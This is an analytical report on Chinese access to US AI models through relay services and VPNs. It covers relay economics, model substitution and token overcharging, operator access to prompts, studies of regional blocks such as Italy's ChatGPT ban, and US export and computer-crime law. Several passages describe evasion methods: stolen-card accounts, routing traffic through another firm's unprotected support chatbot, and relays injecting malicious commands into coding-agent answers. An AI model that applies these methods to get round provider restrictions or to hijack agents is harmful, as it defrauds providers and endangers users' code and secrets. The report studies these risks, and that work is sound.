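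Flat subscriptions give relays much more room to discount. Anthropic's most expensive individual plan costs $200 a month and allows far more usage than $200 would buy through the API. Providers can afford this partly because most subscribers don't come close to the limits. A relay can split one subscription among many customers and use it day and night. If it charges 1 yuan for each dollar of usage at API prices, it covers the $200 subscription once customers have used about $1,400 worth. If they use $2,800 worth, half the revenue is left for the server, replacement accounts and profit.

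Some relays also resell the unused part of other people's allowances, or buy access at discounts meant for companies and universities. These methods break the provider's rules, although someone has paid for the account.

Relays also get access in ways that amount to theft. Some pay for accounts with stolen credit cards, which makes the usage almost free until the cards' owners notice. The software developer Willison (2026), summarising an investigation into the trade, also mentions chargebacks, in which the buyer uses the service and then gets the bank to reverse the payment. Some relays send their customers' requests through another company's unprotected customer-support chatbot, and that company pays the bill. Qian could not establish how much of the supply comes from stolen cards.

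A relay can also cheat its customers by serving a cheaper model than the one they chose or by charging for more tokens than they used. Some extra charges arise without cheating, because providers charge much less for text they have recently processed for the same account, and a relay that keeps switching accounts loses this discount. The customer then repeatedly pays full price for the same long conversation.

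Finally, a relay might sell its logs, the records of what customers asked and what the model answered. Records of programmers working through real problems with Claude could be valuable to a company that wants to train its own model. Several Chinese developers told Qian that relays offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their real profit from the logs. She argues that a relay needs this income to charge as little as 10 percent of the official price.

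The evidence for log sales is weak. Collections of Claude's answers circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but nobody has clearly explained where they came from. They could have come from relays or from people using their own accounts. Qian herself writes that systematic log sales remain unverified, though later in the same article she treats it as demonstrated that users' data reaches buyers. Low prices don't prove that relays sell logs either, because a relay could charge 10 percent of the official price without doing so if it used stolen cards or nearly all the capacity of its subscriptions.

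### How many relays are there?

The largest count of relays comes from Team Cymru, a company that sells data on internet threats. Markovic reported in September 2026 that the company's researchers had confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and that the total later passed 80,000. The researchers kept looking and would have found more relays even if nobody had set up a new one, so the increase doesn't show that the trade grew sevenfold.

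The first 10,867 relays were on 457 networks, and no hosting company had more than about 11 percent of them. If an AI provider persuaded the largest host to remove all its relays, about nine in ten would still be running. Team Cymru gave the addresses it found to the affected AI providers, who can block them, but an operator can move to a new address.

The researchers also examined the traffic of 304 relays hosted with a few American companies. Over eight days in late August, more than 4,000 addresses in China and Hong Kong connected to these relays, sent about 14 terabytes of data and received more than 7. Each address sent about 3.5 gigabytes on average, which is a very large amount of text for one person, so some of the addresses probably belonged to offices or resellers.

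Seventeen relays sent traffic directly to Anthropic's API. They uploaded about 81 gigabytes and downloaded about 1.4, a ratio of 58 to 1. Team Cymru said this could be consistent with large-scale automated querying, but it could not read the prompts or answers, so could not tell whether anyone was using the relays for distillation.

Ordinary programming could produce the same ratio. Each time a programming assistant asks the model for the next step, it typically sends the conversation so far and the relevant files, and it often gets only a few lines back. Someone trying to collect as many of Claude's answers as possible would normally try to get more text back per request. But a company recording long programming sessions to train its own model would have the same ratio as honest users.

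The number of relays is also a poor measure of the number of users. Some Chinese developers set up a private relay for themselves, and a scan may count it the same as a business with thousands of customers. The scan also probably missed many relays. Nearly all of the first 10,867 ran one of two related programs, while Zhang and colleagues found that 11 of the 17 services they identified used a different family of software.

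Chainalysis surveyed 100 relay services for *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models* (2026) and found that 40 percent accepted cryptocurrency, mostly stablecoins, whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. This suggests that many operators want customers outside the Chinese banking system, or to keep their own income out of it. Chainalysis sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

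### Do customers get the model they pay for?

A customer who chooses Claude on a relay sees the word "Claude" and a plausible answer. The relay controls both, so neither proves that Claude wrote the answer.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at CISPA, a German information security research centre, carried out the best-known test. They began with 2,113 papers with published code from two AI conferences in 2024. Ninety-two of these used a language model through an API, and 21 of those used at least one unofficial service. By searching for other projects that used the same services, the researchers identified 17 services and 187 papers that relied on them. Individuals who did not properly disclose their identity ran 15 of the services, and four of the 17 had closed by the time the researchers finished writing.

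The team tested three of the 17 services in depth between September and December 2025. They chose popular, publicly accessible services that offered all eight models they wanted to test, which gave them 24 combinations of service and model. They put the same questions to the official and unofficial APIs, and repeated each test three times.

On 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82 percent correctly through the official API but only about 37 percent through each of the three unofficial services. On a test of legal reasoning, it scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the unofficial services. The gap was much smaller for other models. On 92 to 95 percent of the medical questions, GPT-5-mini was either right through both the official API and an unofficial service or wrong through both.

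The researchers then tried to identify the models with a "fingerprinting" program, which sends a set of questions and compares the answers with those of 60 known models. Eleven of the 24 combinations matched a model other than the advertised one. When the researchers tested the program on their own servers, it wrongly reported a mismatch 3 percent of the time. At that rate, about one of the 11 mismatches would be an error.

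Some of the mismatches look like fraud. Two services sold "GPT-5" whose answers resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model, and one of them charged the full official price. But in four of the 11 cases, the program matched the answers to a newer or more powerful model from the same company, which leaves seven apparent downgrades out of 24. A customer who asked for GPT-5-mini, for instance, seemed to get GPT-5. An operator has no obvious reason to substitute a better model. Perhaps these relays used whatever accounts they had available, or the program confuses closely related models more often in practice than it did in the team's own trial.

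The fingerprint of Gemini-2.5-flash was correct at all three services, so the collapse on the medical test doesn't prove that relays swap models, though people often cite it as proof, as Qian does. Zhang and colleagues suspect that customers got the real model with its "thinking", the reasoning it works through before answering, switched off or cut short to save money. All three services also got almost exactly the same score, so a shared supplier or setting seems more likely than independent cheating. Customers get bad medical answers whether the model is swapped or its thinking is reduced, but a check that only identifies the model would miss the reduced thinking.

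None of the three services sold GPT-5 for close to 14 cents on the dollar, so the audit doesn't directly show what customers of the cheapest relays receive. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between a service's price and its loss of accuracy, and concluded that paying more offers no protection. But with 24 combinations from only three services, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

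A newer study suggests that price may matter somewhat. In October 2026, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both, using questions that the real models usually got right and cheaper models usually got wrong. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave noticeably different answers from the official API, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 7 percent of the time, so the evidence is suggestive but not strong.

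The worst relay answered 41 percent of the Claude questions correctly, while the official API answered all of them correctly. When the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine suspicious relays still looked suspicious, and so did two others. One of those two charged the official price and had passed the first time. In the repeat tests, it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly. The relay may have begun sending some requests to an older model.

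A relay that substitutes a cheaper model for only some of its answers can probably escape notice. In a simulation, the researchers replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, and their test detected the substitution only 4 percent of the time. An ordinary customer would find it even harder to detect, because they have no official answers to compare with.

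Wu and colleagues also compared token counts for one short question. The official API counted 36 input tokens, while three relays counted more than 4,400. The relays may have added hidden instructions to the question or inflated the count. The researchers could check the account balance at one of the three, and it did charge for the extra tokens. Most were charged at a lower rate for recently processed text, but the input still cost about a tenth of a cent, roughly 17 times what 36 ordinary tokens would have cost at that relay. A surplus of this size would hardly matter to a programmer who sends 100,000 tokens at a time, but it could wipe out the discount for someone who asks many short questions.

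The researchers connected from the United States and chose relays with English-language websites that accepted cards or PayPal, so the sample was not random. Relays that serve only Chinese customers may be better or worse.

### What the relay operator can read

A relay has to read a request to forward it. The connections from the customer to the relay and from the relay to the provider are both encrypted, but the relay itself holds the full text. According to *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), this includes every prompt, every answer and everything that passes between the model and the tools it uses. For a programmer, that can mean unpublished code, internal documents and any passwords in the files. The customer can't check whether the operator keeps this material.

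In June 2026 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, also warned developers that relays for foreign models could expose private data and feed an illegal trade in it (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models*). The ministry presumably dislikes Chinese code flowing to American companies as well, but the warning is sound regardless.

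Because many customers of a relay share an account, one customer can sometimes also discover whether another has recently sent a particular long text, as *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) showed.

A dishonest relay can alter the model's answers as well as read them, and so make a programming assistant such as Claude Code run a command on the customer's computer that the model did not generate. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 intermediaries, which found nine that inserted malicious commands and 18 that misused credentials passing through them. Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers from the relays they tested. But they sent only harmless requests without passwords, so they would have missed a relay that tampers with answers only when there is something worth stealing.

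These risks vary greatly between customers. A student who asks for help with homework risks little more than a small prepaid balance and some wrong answers. A programmer who connects a relay to an employer's code also risks the employer's secrets, possibly without the employer's knowledge. Some Chinese developers run a private relay to keep their prompts off a stranger's server, but they still have to find an account that the provider won't close.

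## Do regional blocks reduce use?

Regional blocks probably keep many casual users away, but the early ones did not stop people who badly wanted ChatGPT from using it. The best evidence dates from 2022 to 2024, when OpenAI checked little more than a new user's IP address and phone number. Most of this evidence concerns scientists and programmers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement of the stricter checks that Anthropic introduced in 2025 and 2026.

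### ChatGPT in Chinese preprints

Providers don't publish how many users they have in places they refuse to serve, so researchers have to look for traces of use. In *Where there's a will there's a way*, Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024) looked for these traces in preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate", which turn up in abstracts that scientists asked it to polish.

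The team took thousands of abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. They then ran it on preprints from bioRxiv (biology), medRxiv (medicine) and arXiv (subjects such as physics, mathematics and computer science). They estimated that by August 2023 ChatGPT was used in about 22 percent of preprints from China, compared with 11 percent of those from countries where it was officially available.

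False alarms can't explain a gap that large. The classifier wrongly flagged between 2 and 4.5 percent of preprints from before ChatGPT existed, depending on the site and the group of countries. Chinese chatbots are also an unlikely explanation, because Baidu did not open Ernie Bot, the first major legal one, to the general public until 31 August 2023.

Bao and colleagues also compared preprints posted in the same month, adjusting for subject. They counted a preprint as coming from a place without access only if none of its authors had legal access to ChatGPT. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the classifier flagged these preprints than the others.

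| Preprints compared | First ten weeks (to 5 February 2023) | Whole period (to March 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 | +7.9 |
| arXiv | −2.1 (not significant) | +2.2 |
| Asian countries where English is not an official language | −0.7 (not significant) | +2.2 |

The team singled out the first ten weeks because ChatGPT had no serious rival then, so any AI polishing was almost certainly done with ChatGPT. But those weeks provide very little evidence about the block's effect, because hardly anyone was using ChatGPT for abstracts yet. For a typical biology preprint from a country with access, the classifier's rate was 2.6 percent at the start of the period, barely above its false-alarm rate of 2 percent from before ChatGPT existed. Even a perfect block would have made no visible difference. The arXiv gap of 2.1 points isn't evidence that the block worked either, since the classifier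 had shown a gap of 1.7 points in the same direction before ChatGPT's release.

The figures for the whole period are more useful. They show that Chinese researchers used ChatGPT on many papers even though OpenAI refused Chinese customers and the Chinese state blocked the site.

### Would Chinese scientists have used it even more?

A block can reduce use in a country and still leave it higher than elsewhere. Suppose Chinese scientists would have polished 40 percent of their abstracts with ChatGPT without a block. A block that prevented nearly half of this use would leave 22 percent, twice the rate in countries with access. The 40 percent figure is hypothetical, but demand probably was higher in China, because a program that writes fluent English is more useful to people who have to publish in a foreign language.

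The comparison among Asian countries is meant to address this. Scientists in South Korea, for example, also have to publish in English but could use ChatGPT legally. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the Asian countries without access, which makes it less likely that the block prevented much use. However, more than 80 percent of all preprints from places without access came from China. The comparison is therefore mostly between China and its neighbours, and anything else that sets China apart, such as how hard its universities push staff to publish, could produce the same gap.

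The classifier also counts papers rather than scientists. The 22 percent could come from a much smaller share of scientists, because a doctoral student with one working account can polish the abstracts of a whole laboratory. The classifier also doesn't detect scientists who used ChatGPT only to write code or summarise articles. Bao and colleagues point out that if scientists in countries with access did more of this, the true gap would be smaller than the one they measured.

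They also acknowledge that scientists may be better than other workers at finding workarounds, and more motivated to look for them. A biologist in Wuhan with a paper to submit, for example, has a much stronger reason to buy an account than many other workers do.

Even so, assuming that people don't use ChatGPT in countries without official access is risky. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) groups countries by official availability, but acknowledges that people may have used VPNs to get round the restrictions. If the preprints are representative, this could be a serious problem for such comparisons.

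### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy is a better test of a block's effect because the same people had ChatGPT, lost it and got it back. On 31 March 2023 the Italian data protection authority banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled access for users in Italy. The authority lifted the ban on 28 April.

Researchers have studied the effect of banning ChatGPT using data from GitHub, where programmers' public work is dated and often shows the author's location. They couldn't see who was using ChatGPT, so they inferred it from programmers' output. If output fell and stayed down, some programmers had presumably stopped using ChatGPT. If output didn't change, they may have evaded the ban, or ChatGPT may not have been helping them much.

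The most quoted result comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), which reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50 percent for the first two business days of the ban and then recovered. "Output" here means publishing a release, a finished version of a program that others can download. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. About 960 of the Italians in the sample did so, and roughly 23 of them would have published a release on a normal day. The estimate implies that about 11 a day did so during those two days. With numbers this small, the true fall could have been anything from a tenth to nine tenths. The same users' more common activities, such as submitting code, did not change significantly.

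The paper also has the most direct evidence of evasion. On the first working day of the ban, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point scale than an estimate of their level without it. The increase faded over the next three days. Over the week, use of bridges to Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9 percent. Bridges are unlisted ways into the network that are harder to block. The paper concludes that developers lost two days to finding a way round the ban and then carried on as before. That is plausible, but someone who searches for a VPN may never install one, and Tor has many other uses.

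In their revision a year later, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) instead found no significant change in overall output. Less experienced users became slightly more productive, and project owners accepted more of these users' proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving less experienced users faulty code that they struggled to correct. Experienced users closed fewer issues (the bug reports and requests attached to a project).

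Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed more people for longer and found that productivity fell by 6.4 percent during the ban, which they also describe as a 6.4 percent gain from having access. Productivity fell by 15.2 percent among the newest quarter of users and had not fully recovered four weeks after the ban ended.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
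|---|---|---|---|
| Users | over 8,000 | over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Italy compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Part of the ban covered | first 5 business days | first 4 business days | all 4 weeks |
| Main measure | whether a user published a release that day | whether a user did any productive work that day | weekly total of new projects, code submissions and proposed changes |
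| Overall result | down about 50% for two days, among users with an organisation | no significant change | down 6.4% |
| By experience | clear fall only for accounts opened before 2016 | newer half did slightly more, older half closed fewer issues | newest quarter down 15.2%, no clear change for the rest |

### Why do the Italian studies disagree?

The answer depends partly on the choice of measure. A software release follows a long stretch of work, and most programmers don't publish one in a given week. Either two days of disruption or chance can delay a dozen releases without much effect on anything else.

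The different lengths of the studies don't fully explain their different results. Bonabi and colleagues argue that a few days are too short to show the effect on work that takes weeks. But they estimate that work was already 7.9 percent below normal in the first week, when Kreitmeir and Raschky saw no overall change. The choice of measure doesn't seem to explain the difference either. One team recorded whether people worked and the other counted how much they did, but the 2024 paper found broadly similar results when it used counts.

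The two teams also defined "less experienced" differently. In the 2024 paper, the term covers anyone who joined GitHub in 2017 or later, including people with six years on the site. In the 2025 study, it covers only the quarter who joined most recently. ChatGPT may have helped real beginners while slowing down people with a few years' practice, though neither study tested this. Alternatively, the effects may have been small compared with the normal variation in programmers' work.

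If the 6.4 percent figure is right, some Italians went without ChatGPT. The ban was easy to evade, since people who already had an account mostly needed only a VPN. Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs made little difference to their results, because the fall was much the same in the first week, before many people would have had time to get one. The search data weaken that argument, because Italians were already searching for VPNs on the first working day.

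The study's weekly estimates are better suited to detecting evasion. Output was 7.9 percent below normal in the first week, 2.9 percent in the second and 0.7 percent in the third, as one would expect if more people found a way round the block each week. But in the fourth week it was 7.4 percent below normal. That week included an Italian public holiday on a Tuesday, and many Italians also take the Monday off, which the study's adjustment for holidays may not capture. The estimates are noisy, and only the first is clearly different from zero.

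Italians who couldn't or wouldn't use a VPN had few alternatives. According to the 2024 paper, Claude and Google's Bard remained accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues point out that neither had launched in Italy. GitHub's paid programming assistant was still available, and they found no sign that many people switched to it.

### Is Singapore's Claude use really Chinese?

More recent evidence comes from Anthropic's own statistics, which some writers think include hidden Chinese users. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, notes that Singapore "surprisingly" had the world's highest Claude use per head in April 2026 (the quotation marks are hers). Chongluadao suggests more openly that Chinese users may have skewed the figure, because they often pretend to be in Singapore.

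This certainly happens to some extent. Qian's VPN server is in Singapore, so Anthropic presumably counts her as a Singaporean user. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* summarises a report that staff at one large Chinese company used Claude through a network connected to its Singapore entity. It is hard to work out how much of Singapore's total such people make up.

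Anthropic publishes an index that divides a country's share of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, by its share of the working-age population. A country whose use is proportional to that population scores 1. Singapore scored 4.6 in September 2025. *Claude AI Usage by Country* (2026), by the blogger muratesmer, reports that Israel led the January 2026 edition with 4.90, followed by Singapore with 4.19, and that the United States scored 3.69. Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026) ranks Singapore first in a sample from February, ahead of Israel, Luxembourg and Switzerland.

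These are all rich countries, and Singapore's wealth explains much of its score. Anthropic found that a country with 1 percent higher GDP per head tends to have a 0.7 percent higher score. Singaporeans also use AI in general more than people in most countries. Fintech News Singapore's *Singapore Surpasses Traditional Economic Powerhouses in AI Adoption* cites a Stanford University report that put adoption there at 61 percent in the second half of 2025, second only to the United Arab Emirates.

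A rough calculation shows that Singapore's ranking could conceal little use from China. If Singaporeans had used Claude as much per person as Americans did in the January edition, only about 12 percent of Singapore's conversations would be unexplained. Australia, which has more than four times as many people, accounted for 1.6 percent of Claude.ai conversations in February, so Singapore's share was probably around 0.4 percent. Even if half of Singapore's conversations had come from China, they would have made up only about 0.2 percent of the world total.

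Chinese use of Claude could be much larger than this without affecting Singapore's score. Someone in Shanghai who connects through Los Angeles counts as one of millions of American users. The index is also based on chat conversations, so it would miss API traffic from relays.

Singapore has since lost first place to Australia. In July 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reported that Australians were using Claude more than six times as much as expected for the country's population. The identity checks that Anthropic introduced in April may have driven out Chinese users who posed as Singaporeans, but the change in ranking doesn't establish this. The company had also switched from single-week samples to continuous sampling, as Anthropic (2026) explained in June, and Australians may simply have started using Claude more.

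### Small obstacles

In *Censored*, her 2018 book about the Chinese internet, the political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that a government's block can work even if people can get round it. If forbidden information takes a little extra time, money or effort to get, which she calls friction, most people won't bother, because they are busy and only mildly interested. The few who are determined will still get it, but the government can tolerate that.

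Data on Chinese VPN use fit this fairly well. In *Behind the Great Firewall*, Batke and Edelson (2026) studied leaked reports from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that monitored internet traffic in Xinjiang for the first seven months of 2023. Only about 4 percent of the traffic crossing Xinjiang's borders went to or came from another country. They estimate that a few percent of people in China use a VPN, whereas earlier estimates ran from 3 to 30 percent. On an average day, about 48,000 internet addresses connected to Google, in a region with perhaps 13 million mobile users. Most of those addresses exchanged too little data with Google to have loaded a page of search results.

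Xinjiang is the most heavily policed part of China, and the authorities there have severely punished people just for having WhatsApp on their phones. Fear may explain more of the low VPN use there than inconvenience does. Batke and Edelson think VPN use elsewhere in China could be two or three times as high and still be below 10 percent.

One episode in the data does suggest that obstacles reduce use. Around the start of June 2023, the number of WhatsApp users in the region grew by several orders of magnitude within a few weeks. The researchers suspect that either a new workaround or a technical change briefly let more traffic through. If so, the obstacle had been keeping a great many people who wanted WhatsApp from using it.

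Other research suggests that use depends on people's interest as well as on the obstacles they face. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a 2019 experiment by Yuyu Chen and David Yang, who gave Chinese internet users free tools for getting past the firewall. Access alone did not increase demand for uncensored information. People began to read it, and their views changed, only when the researchers also encouraged them to read it. For people like these, a lack of interest mattered at least as much as the firewall. Kreitmeir and Raschky also cite work by William Hobbs and Roberts, who found that Chinese users turned to circumvention tools when the government suddenly blocked Instagram. People who already use a service daily will go to more trouble to keep it than others will to try it. The jump in Italian VPN searches looks like the same reaction.

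The preprints also fit Roberts's argument. Scientists had a strong professional reason to use ChatGPT, and many of their papers show signs of its use, while most of the population doesn't use a VPN. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for papers and the second is for people. VPN use also tracks the use of American AI models imperfectly, since customers of mirror sites and relays don't need a VPN.

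Since 2023, Chinese users have gained good chatbots of their own. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported in September 2025 that the absence of American products had spurred the growth of models from companies such as Alibaba and Baidu. A student who wants help with an essay can easily use one of these, so a small obstacle should put off more casual users than it did when ChatGPT had no real competitor.

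The other change is the growth of cheap relays. Roberts's argument depends on evading a block costing more than obeying it, but a programmer who accepts the risks of a relay can save money by evading the block. Qian argues that blocks raise the cost of access and so create a profitable market for anyone who can lower it.

A block that deters nearly everyone can still leave many users. China has more than a billion people online, so 3 percent of them would be over 30 million. A provider that only wants to stay out of the Chinese consumer market could consider that a success. But the block would be of little use to a provider worried about distillation, because inconvenience doesn't deter users as determined as the AI laboratories it most wants to stop.

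It would be hard to repeat the preprint study today to find out which effect is stronger. In early 2023 a polished abstract from Beijing was almost certainly written with ChatGPT, but by 2026 it could just as well have been written with a Chinese model that the author was allowed to use.

### What about companies?

No study has measured how much regional restrictions reduce use by companies. The preprints come mostly from researchers, and GitHub shows what individual programmers do in public. Neither source includes companies' private code or internal documents.

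The closest thing to a comparison of the ban's effects at work and at home comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper. Releases fell among Italians who listed an organisation on their profile, but not detectably among those who didn't. They noted in their 2024 revision that many firms forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so employees may have had to use a private laptop or wait. That would suggest the ban had a greater effect at work. But the result rests on a few dozen releases, and the main results of the larger revision don't separate users who listed an organisation from the rest.

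The evidence on Chinese companies consists only of reports and one estimate. Osawa wrote that Anthropic had "quietly flourished" in China because businesses, including large technology firms, got round its restrictions. The Anthropic executive's estimate of what the ownership rule would cost the company was a forecast, and Anthropic hasn't said how much business it lost. To measure the loss, someone would have to match Anthropic's accounts to their ultimate owners before and after September 2025, and identify employees who kept using Claude through a relay after their employer's account closed.

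## Why does breaking the rule cost a large firm more than a person?

A person acting alone who gets round a regional restriction usually risks little more than losing their account. A large firm also risks losing a service its staff depend on, and getting into trouble with auditors, investors and governments. Many of the written penalties are the same for both, so they explain only part of the difference. The rest arises because the firm has more to lose and any of its employees can reveal the violation.

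A user can break the provider's terms, the law of the provider's country or the law where they live, and breaking one doesn't always mean breaking the others. A programmer in Shanghai who reaches Claude through a VPN breaks Anthropic's terms and usually Chinese internet rules, but perhaps not American law. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group may break only Anthropic's terms.

### What the provider can do

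If Anthropic closes an ineligible individual's account, that person usually loses only their saved conversations and perhaps the rest of a month's subscription. A relay's customer can lose a prepaid balance if the operator disappears, and can hardly complain to Anthropic. No AI provider is known to have sued an individual just for using a model from the wrong country. A lawsuit would cost far more than the provider could recover, because someone who paid $20 for a $20 service has caused it almost no financial loss.

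As with an individual, a court might award the provider very little for the breach if an ineligible company has paid the full price for everything it used. The provider would have a stronger claim against a company that paid with stolen cards or trained a competing model on the answers.

Losing the service is therefore a greater risk to a firm than a claim for damages. Anthropic's mistaken suspension of the Argentine firm Belo showed how disruptive that can be. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) describes a lawsuit by Legion, a legal technology company, over the US government's order of June 2026. Legion alleged that its business suffered significantly when its Canadian teams lost access to Anthropic's models. Closing a firm's account for breach of contract would cause the same disruption as the government order.

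HSF Kramer advises companies to review their contracts with AI suppliers and to plan for suddenly losing a model. A firm that knows it is ineligible needs such a plan more than most. According to the Free Press Journal, Anthropic says it closes accounts that break its rules anywhere in the world. An office in a supported country therefore gives no protection once Anthropic knows who owns it.

### Export controls and sanctions

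In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that two large Chinese companies had kept using Claude. Ant gave employees corporate accounts linked to its Singapore entity, and ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through VPNs. According to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026), these practices reportedly breach Anthropic's terms but do not break American or Chinese law. Carlini repeated this as fact. The claim seems right about American export controls but too confident about other laws.

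No export control applied to Anthropic's models until June 2026 (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). The Commerce Department's order barring foreign nationals covered two models and lasted from 12 to 30 June. Anthropic switched both models off worldwide, so ordinary users could not access them. Existing controls do not cover even large-scale, unauthorised distillation (Osmonbekov, Fortune, 2026). A Chinese company that used Claude outside those dates therefore probably broke no export rule, unless it was under sanctions or other trade restrictions.

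Where a rule does apply, users can be liable as well as sellers. The U.S. Code's *§ 4819. Penalties* covers anyone who helps with a violation, acts with intent to evade the rules, or knowingly buys or uses something exported in breach of them. The maximum criminal penalty is a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The eCFR's *§ 6.3 Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties* lists the fixed sum as $374,474, and as $377,700 under the emergency-powers law behind most American sanctions. Agencies normally raise these amounts every year, but the government cancelled the 2026 increase (Baker McKenzie, 2026) because a shutdown had prevented statisticians from producing the price data for October 2025 (OMB, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation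 Adjustments for 2026*).

Congress may make the penalties much heavier. U.S. Congress' *To amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018* would raise the maximum civil penalty to $1.2 million or four times the value of the transaction. A House committee approved the bill 44 to 0 in April 2026, according to Congress Docket's *H.R. 5853* (2025).

The authorities are much less likely to pursue a student than a multinational. In testimony to Congress in February 2026, the official in charge of export enforcement at the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) admitted that the growing number and complexity of violations outpaced the department's resources. With too few investigators, the department has little reason to pursue one person who used a chatbot to write essays. If it did, the student would face the same penalty limits as a multinational. A fine of $374,474 would ruin most students, and only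 people can go to prison.

A company can also commit many violations, each with its own maximum penalty. KPMG's *U.S. BIS reaches settlement with manufacturer for export control violations* (2026) describes a Californian manufacturer that sold about $400,000 worth of brushes through distributors to two Chinese companies on the Entity List, a US list of foreign organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. The sales amounted to 18 violations, so the maximum penalty at the current rate would have been about $6.7 million. The manufacturer agreed to a penalty of $1.7 million, more than four times the value of the sales, but the department suspended it, so the company may never have to pay.

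Some penalties matter only to businesses. The department can ban a violator from exporting controlled goods. After a criminal conviction, the ban can last ten years and extend to other companies under the same ownership or control. An electronics group could lose far more from such a ban than from any fine, but the ban would not affect a student who exports nothing.

### When is getting round a block unlawful access?

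American computer-crime law raises harder questions than export controls do. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization" and obtains information. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and the computer's owner can sue if the loss is large enough. If someone uses a model after its provider has refused to serve them, a court would have to decide whether they lacked authorization or only broke a contract.

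In a similar case, the company 3Taps copied and republished listings from the classified advertising website Craigslist. Craigslist sent it a letter forbidding further access and blocked its IP addresses, but 3Taps continued through other addresses and proxy servers. In *Craigslist Inc. v. 3taps Inc*, the federal judge Charles Breyer (2013) refused to dismiss the claim that this was unlawful access. He ruled that Craigslist could withdraw permission from a particular visitor even though it had opened its site to everyone. 3Taps clearly knew that Craigslist had done so, because it had to get round the block.

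Breyer relied on the personal letter as well as the block, so the ruling doesn't necessarily condemn every VPN user, even though a VPN also gets past a block by changing the visitor's address. He distinguished 3Taps from people who break terms of use that hardly anybody reads, and remarked that the average person doesn't use anonymous proxies to defy a personal ban, which was probably truer in 2013 than it is now. The ruling only allowed the case to continue and did not find 3Taps liable.

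The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who looked up a number plate in a police database for money had not broken the Act, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the government's reading would have made liability depend on private rules such as a website's terms of service.

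A Lawfare commentary uses the Court's image of a gate to sum up the decision. Bypassing a closed gate breaks the law, but merely breaking a promise about how to behave online does not. The Court declined to decide whether a contract can close a gate or only a technical barrier can. According to the American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, it is also uncertain whether a letter like Craigslist's can close one, and courts will probably read the law narrowly.

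The following year, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, applied this reasoning in *hiQ Labs, Inc. v. LinkedIn Corporation* (2022). LinkedIn had told hiQ Labs to stop copying public profiles from its site, and the company had carried on. The court concluded that hiQ had probably not broken the CFAA. Anyone could view the profiles without permission, so LinkedIn couldn't create a CFAA violation by refusing one particular visitor. This greatly weakens the 3Taps ruling, because Craigslist's listings were public too.

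The hiQ decision doesn't help Claude users as much, because Claude requires an account. Under the court's rule, which the National Law Review quotes, people break the CFAA if they circumvent a computer's "generally applicable rules regarding access permissions", such as a password requirement. A provider could argue that its country block is one of these rules. In 2016, the same court ruled against Power Ventures, a company that kept accessing Facebook accounts after Facebook sent it a letter and blocked its IP address. Much of Facebook's data was behind a login, unlike the LinkedIn profiles that hiQ scraped.

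Using someone else's password can also count as acting without authorization. In *Nosal II*, which Borel (2022) quotes, the court found that a former employee had done this by using current employees' logins. A person who uses a stolen Claude account is in much the same position. The law is less clear for someone who buys an account that the seller opened to sell.

No court appears to have ruled on an AI provider's regional restriction, so the last column of this table is an extrapolation from these cases.

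| What the user does | What they get round | Closest case | Is it unlawful access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore opens an account in its own name | Only the terms | *Van Buren* | Probably not |
| Someone in Shanghai opens an account through a VPN | The terms and a block on Chinese addresses | None is very close | Unclear |
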